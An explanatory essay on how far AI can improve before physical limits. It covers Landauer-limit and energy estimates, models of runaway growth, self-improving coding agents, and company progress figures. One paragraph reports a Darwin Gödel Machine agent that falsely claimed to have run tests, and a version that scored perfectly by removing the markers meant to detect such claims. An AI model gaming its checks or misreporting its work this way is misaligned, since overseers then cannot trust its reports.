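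Steam engines are a better comparison. In the early eighteenth century, Thomas Newcomen's engines turned about 1% or less of the energy in their coal into useful work. The best gas-fired power stations now manage more than 60%. Engineers built later engines using machines driven by earlier ones. The second law of thermodynamics allowed this improvement, but it sets a maximum efficiency for any engine. Similarly, Landauer's limit sets a maximum number of erasures per joule, and conventional computers can keep improving until they reach it.

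A closed program has similar room to improve within the limit on what it can learn about the world. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that representing or searching the same information differently can make different parts of it usable.

### Forethought's estimate

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates how far AI is from its physical limits. The paper measures progress in "effective compute", so a new program that gets the same result with half as many operations counts the same as having twice as many chips. Forethought calls its estimate rough and says that progress could slow long before reaching any physical limit.

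The largest part of the estimate is for software. Forethought assumes that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning, or 10^15 per second for about 30 years. It also assumes that training GPT-6, which did not exist at the time, would take 10^29 operations. If an operation is equally useful in both cases, software that learned as efficiently as a brain would need five orders of magnitude fewer operations.

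Forethought then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for learning more efficiently than a brain. Its reasons are that people spend little of their lives in focused study, that they have to communicate through language, and that evolution found the brain's methods by blind search. This brings the total to 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12. None of these figures comes from a law of physics. The brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but nobody knows how many operations it would take to match the brain's work, or how much better a learner could be.

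The estimate for chips uses more physics:

1. At room temperature, the Landauer limit allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule.
2. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one 8-bit number loses 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives a maximum of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule.
4. Chips in 2025 managed about 10^13 operations per joule, so they could improve by a factor of 3 million, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude. Forethought rounds this to six.

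The limit in step 1 comes from physics and the efficiency in step 4 was measured, but the 10 erasures in step 2 are a guess. For comparison, *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) assumes that an operation takes between 30 and 3,000 transistor switches, even with 4-bit numbers. If each switch erased one bit, the maximum would be between 10^17 and 10^19 operations per joule, which would leave room for four to six orders of magnitude of improvement. A reversible chip could exceed all these figures.

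Ho and his co-authors mainly studied how far engineers can improve chips of the present kind. They added up the energy needed to switch the transistors and to charge the wires between them. Their central estimate for 16-bit numbers is 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Forethought bases its figure of two orders of magnitude for the current type of chip on this estimate. Even with this limit, such chips could do about 10^35 operations on a year of the world's energy supply, roughly ten billion times as many as it took to train GPT-4.

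The remaining improvement comes from using more energy. Forethought estimates that AI chips use 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and that this share could grow a hundredfold. It also estimates that solar power on Earth could supply 3,000 times as much energy as people use now. People use about 2 × 10^13 watts, and 3,000 times that is about a third of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Together, the two increases give a factor of 300,000, or about five orders of magnitude. Collecting everything the sun emits would add another nine.

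| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude | Physics and measurements | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 (range 9 to 15) | None that sets a limit | The brain's operations, GPT-6's training, and how far learning can surpass a brain's |
| Chips | 6 | The Landauer limit and the efficiency of current chips | Bits erased per operation, and how close a fast chip can get to the limit |
| Energy on Earth | 5 | Sunlight and current electricity use | AI's future share, and how much of the planet people would cover with solar panels |
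| Energy in space | 9 | The sun's output | Whether anyone could build the collectors |

The total is 32 orders of magnitude, but more than a third of that depends on guesses about software. Cannell's claim that the brain is already close to the practical limits of efficiency would, if true, mainly affect the chip estimate.

How much a 10^32-fold speedup helps depends on the problem. If each extra item doubles the work, the speedup lets a machine handle only about 106 more items in the same time, because 10^32 is about 2^106. It can handle vastly more if the work grows slowly with the number of items.

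### Whether superintelligence would need too much energy

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that a superintelligence built from today's kind of chip would need far more energy than any country has. They calculate its power by multiplying four numbers:

- **The power of one human brain**, which they put at 12 watts.
- **The relative efficiency of brains and computers.** They estimate that a computer needs 2.7 × 10^13 times as much energy as a brain to do the same work.
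- **The number of people it has to match.** They use 8 billion, because people achieve much more together than alone.
- **How far it has to surpass them.** They use a factor of three, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

The result is 7.8 × 10^24 watts, about 2% of the sun's output. A machine that only had to surpass one person would need about 10^15 watts, roughly 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

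Almost all of this comes from the relative efficiency of computers and brains. If computers were as efficient as brains, surpassing all of humanity would take about 290 gigawatts by the same formula, about a quarter of US capacity.

Stiefel and Coggan base the relative efficiency on the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss project that simulates brain tissue in great biological detail. Simulating one second of activity in 10 million mouse neurons took 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours. Scaled up to a human brain, the power needed is 2.7 gigawatts. They say this makes the brain 9 × 10^8 times as efficient, but dividing 2.7 gigawatts by the brain's 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10^8. They then multiply by 30,000 because the simulation runs that much slower than a real brain. Correcting the division would make their final figures a quarter as large, which would not change their conclusion.

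The main error is assuming that a machine has to simulate a brain to match it. Simulating any device in detail takes much more work than the device itself does. Suppose a person imitates a laptop by doing its arithmetic with pencil and paper, at ten seconds per operation. Her brain uses 120 joules per operation, while a 150-watt laptop that does 10^12 operations per second uses 1.5 × 10^-10 joules per operation. By this method, the laptop is nearly a trillion times as efficient as the brain, but the method measures how well the brain imitates a laptop, not how well it does its own work, at which it is efficient. Judging a laptop by how efficiently it simulates a brain puts the laptop at the same kind of disadvantage.

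Stiefel and Coggan anticipate part of this objection. They accept that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, and that leaving out the biological detail might save a factor of 1,000. But they assert without proof that the machine would still have to do the same amount of computation, and that no clever program could avoid this.

Recent AI results count against it. OpenAI said that each of the ten mathematical results it published in August 2026 cost less than $2,000. Even if all of that money went on electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, each result would have used less than about 7 × 10^10 joules. On Stiefel and Coggan's figures, simulating one second of human thought takes 7.7 × 10^13 joules, about a thousand times more. Even with the thousandfold saving they allow, the energy used for a whole proof would simulate only about one second of a mathematician's thinking. This comparison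 leaves out the energy used to train the model and to attempt problems it failed to solve. Proving theorems is also much narrower than the superintelligence they have in mind. But the comparison shows that a machine can match some of a brain's most difficult work without doing anything like the computation in their simulation.

### When improvement would run away

How much room physics leaves for improvement does not determine how fast an AI could improve. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) defines runaway growth as capability reaching infinity in a finite time, and examines when limited resources rule this out.

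Suppose an AI's capability *I* grows at a rate of *a* × *I*^*p*, where *p* describes how strongly capability feeds back into further improvement. If *p* is 1, growth is exponential. If *p* is greater than 1, capability reaches infinity after a time of *I*₀^(1−*p*)/(*a*(*p* − 1)), where *I*₀ is the starting capability. For example, if *I*₀ is 1 and *a* is 0.1 per year, capability after ten years reaches about 2.7 when *p* is 1 and infinity when *p* is 2.

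Energy matters because a data centre with a fixed power supply can erase only so many bits per second. Jafari and colleagues assume that the improvement per erased bit is at most a constant multiplied by a factor that depends on the AI's current capability, *I*. They prove that if this factor grows no faster than *I*, a power cap rules out runaway growth. The same holds for a cap on how fast the machine can move data or use its memory.

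So a power cap alone does not stop the equation from reaching infinity in a finite time. It still does so at constant power if doubling an AI's capability quadruples the improvement it gets from each joule. Where the theorem applies, it still allows exponential growth, which could be fast enough to transform the world.

In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord describes a model from economics that researchers often use to estimate how strong the feedback might be. Suppose AI systems do all the research, the number of chips stays the same, and *A* is how efficiently the software uses them. Doubling *A* is then like doubling the number of researchers, which speeds up progress by a factor of 2^λ, where λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. But ideas also get harder to find as *A* rises, at a rate measured by β. Together,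 these effects make *A* grow at a rate proportional to *A*^(1 + λ − β).

If λ is greater than β, the exponent is greater than 1 and growth in the model is faster than exponential, even though the chips and power supply never change. If β is greater, growth is slower than exponential. In reality, growth would stop at the limits of software, but those limits might be many orders of magnitude away.

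Ord thinks equations of this kind make runaway growth look too easy because they treat improvement as continuous. In practice, an AI has to design a successor, train it and put it to work before the successor can improve anything. If each round takes at least a month, there are at most 12 rounds in a year, and each multiplies capability by some finite amount. Growth can be much faster than exponential, but it cannot reach infinity by any particular date unless the rounds shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time.

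The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose AIs that do research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on computers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. After four years, computing speed would be infinite. But suppose no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because factories need that long to make new chips. Then the first five doublings still take just under four years, but after that there is one every month.

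Forethought's figure for software, twelve orders of magnitude, is about 40 doublings. At two years each, these would take 80 years. In Solomonoff's version they would take less than four years, and the one-month floor would raise that to just under seven. The floor rules out infinite growth but still allows very fast expansion. Ord adds that even a tenfold speed-up with no feedback would produce a decade of progress each year.

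The minimum time an improvement takes depends greatly on its kind. An AI might rewrite the instructions and tools around a language model in seconds, while a better way of training models takes months and a new technology for making chips can take decades. Ord expects that improving only the parts that can be changed fastest would soon stop helping. He thinks growth would probably speed up as machines took over research from people, then settle into a fast exponential, and finally level off near some ceiling.

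Measuring *p* won't reliably show whether growth is about to run away. Jafari and colleagues propose to estimate it from records of benchmark scores and resources, and claim that rescaling the individual test scores doesn't change the estimate. But the same progress can be exponential on one scale and linear on another. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, so the exponent is 0 on the Elo scale and 1 on the odds scale. Growth reaches infinity in a finite time either on both scales or on neither, but a few years of data can't show which. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. This is faster than exponential, but if the pattern continues, the measure won't reach infinity in a finite time.

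Some measures can also become infinite after an unremarkable change. If a machine stops making mistakes, its average time between mistakes becomes infinite, but its reliability has only risen to 100%. The capability scale that Jafari and colleagues recommend has the opposite problem. It can never become infinite, because it measures how far an AI's errors have fallen towards the lowest possible level and so has a maximum by definition.

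### Programs that improve their own code

The improvements observed in working systems are much more modest. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026. It distinguishes "bounded self-refinement", in which a system improves according to a fixed outside test, from open-ended self-improvement, in which the system also changes the test or the method of improvement. Nearly all the papers are about the bounded kind, usually with people checking the results.

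How much a system improves seems to depend on how good the test is. Chen and his co-authors find the strongest gains where a proof checker or running code can check the result, and the weakest where a model judges its own work. They cite Huang and colleagues, who found that language models mostly cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make their answers worse. In a study of literary translation with nine language models, revising a draft mainly improved its fluency and style, with smaller and less consistent gains in accuracy.

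The Darwin Gödel Machine, presented in 2025 by researchers from the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI, is one of the clearest examples of a program that rewrites itself. It uses tests in place of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires. It starts with a simple coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit and run code. The agent reviews tasks it has failed and proposes a change to its own code. The new version then attempts a set of programming tasks and, if it still works, joins an archive. The system picks later parents from the whole archive, favouring better versions but sometimes choosing weaker ones, since their descendants can turn out to be strong.

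After 80 rounds of self-improvement, the agent solved 50% of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, up from 20%. On a test with several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included better file-editing tools and a step that generates several solutions and chooses between them. The agent did worse when the researchers prevented it from improving the part that makes improvements.

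This is real self-improvement, but the language model inside the agent and the procedure for choosing parents never changed, so the agent learned to make better use of a fixed model. In one experiment, the researchers wanted the agent to stop claiming that it had run tests when it had not. One version got a perfect score by removing the researchers' markers for detecting such claims, another case of a test score rising without the intended improvement.

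Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, uses Gemini language models to propose changes to programs. An automatic test scores each program, and the best ones become the starting point for further changes. According to Google, AlphaEvolve found a better way to assign jobs to machines in the company's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. It also sped up an important part of Gemini's training code by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%.

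The last result is a small feedback loop, since Gemini helped speed up the training of its own successors. But at 1% per generation, halving the training time would take 69 generations. It would take many other improvements of this kind to make much difference, and each one leaves less waste to remove.

### Figures from AI companies

AI companies now use their models for much of their own programming, but outsiders have to rely on what the companies publish about it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, regularly tests how much its models can speed up a program that trains a small AI model. It reports that its best model in May 2025 made the program about 3 times faster, and its best in April 2026 made it about 52 times faster.

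This is a large improvement in the model's programming skill, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times faster. The test starts from a program with plenty of room for improvement, while engineers have already spent years speeding up the code that trains the largest models. Running the test again on the improved code also wouldn't make it another 52 times faster.

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* gives other signs of rapid progress. On a benchmark that requires AI systems to reproduce results, their success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly perfect 15 months later. The organisation METR measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. It found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the longest METR can measure. Ord notes that this measure could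 in principle become infinite if a model did such tasks perfectly, even if it still lacked creativity or could not learn from experience.

Anthropic also says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026. Chen and colleagues note that people still decided which research problems mattered, which is harder to automate because it is unclear how to test whether a problem was worth choosing. The share of code Claude writes also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If programming takes half of a team's time, making it instantaneous would only double the team's speed.

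There is some evidence that progress sped up in early 2026. Anthropic tracks its models with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post on LessWrong, reports that the trend became steeper with Mythos Preview. If the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points per year, a factor of 1.86. If it began with Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points per year, a factor of 4.28.

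These estimates differ widely because they depend heavily on the choice of starting point. The higher rate would mean a gain of about 11 points in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but the post gives a gain of about 8, read from the graph. A single strong model could be a one-off jump, and a better model could come from more chips or data instead of AI research assistants. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

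All these gains come from making better use of ordinary computers or from using more of them. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best version is a program that any laptop could run, apart from the language model it calls, and a person could in principle have written it at the start. None of these systems has a method for deciding, for every program, whether it halts. They are also far from the physical limits on energy use. An H100 uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules per operation, around 250 million times the minimum for erasing one bit.
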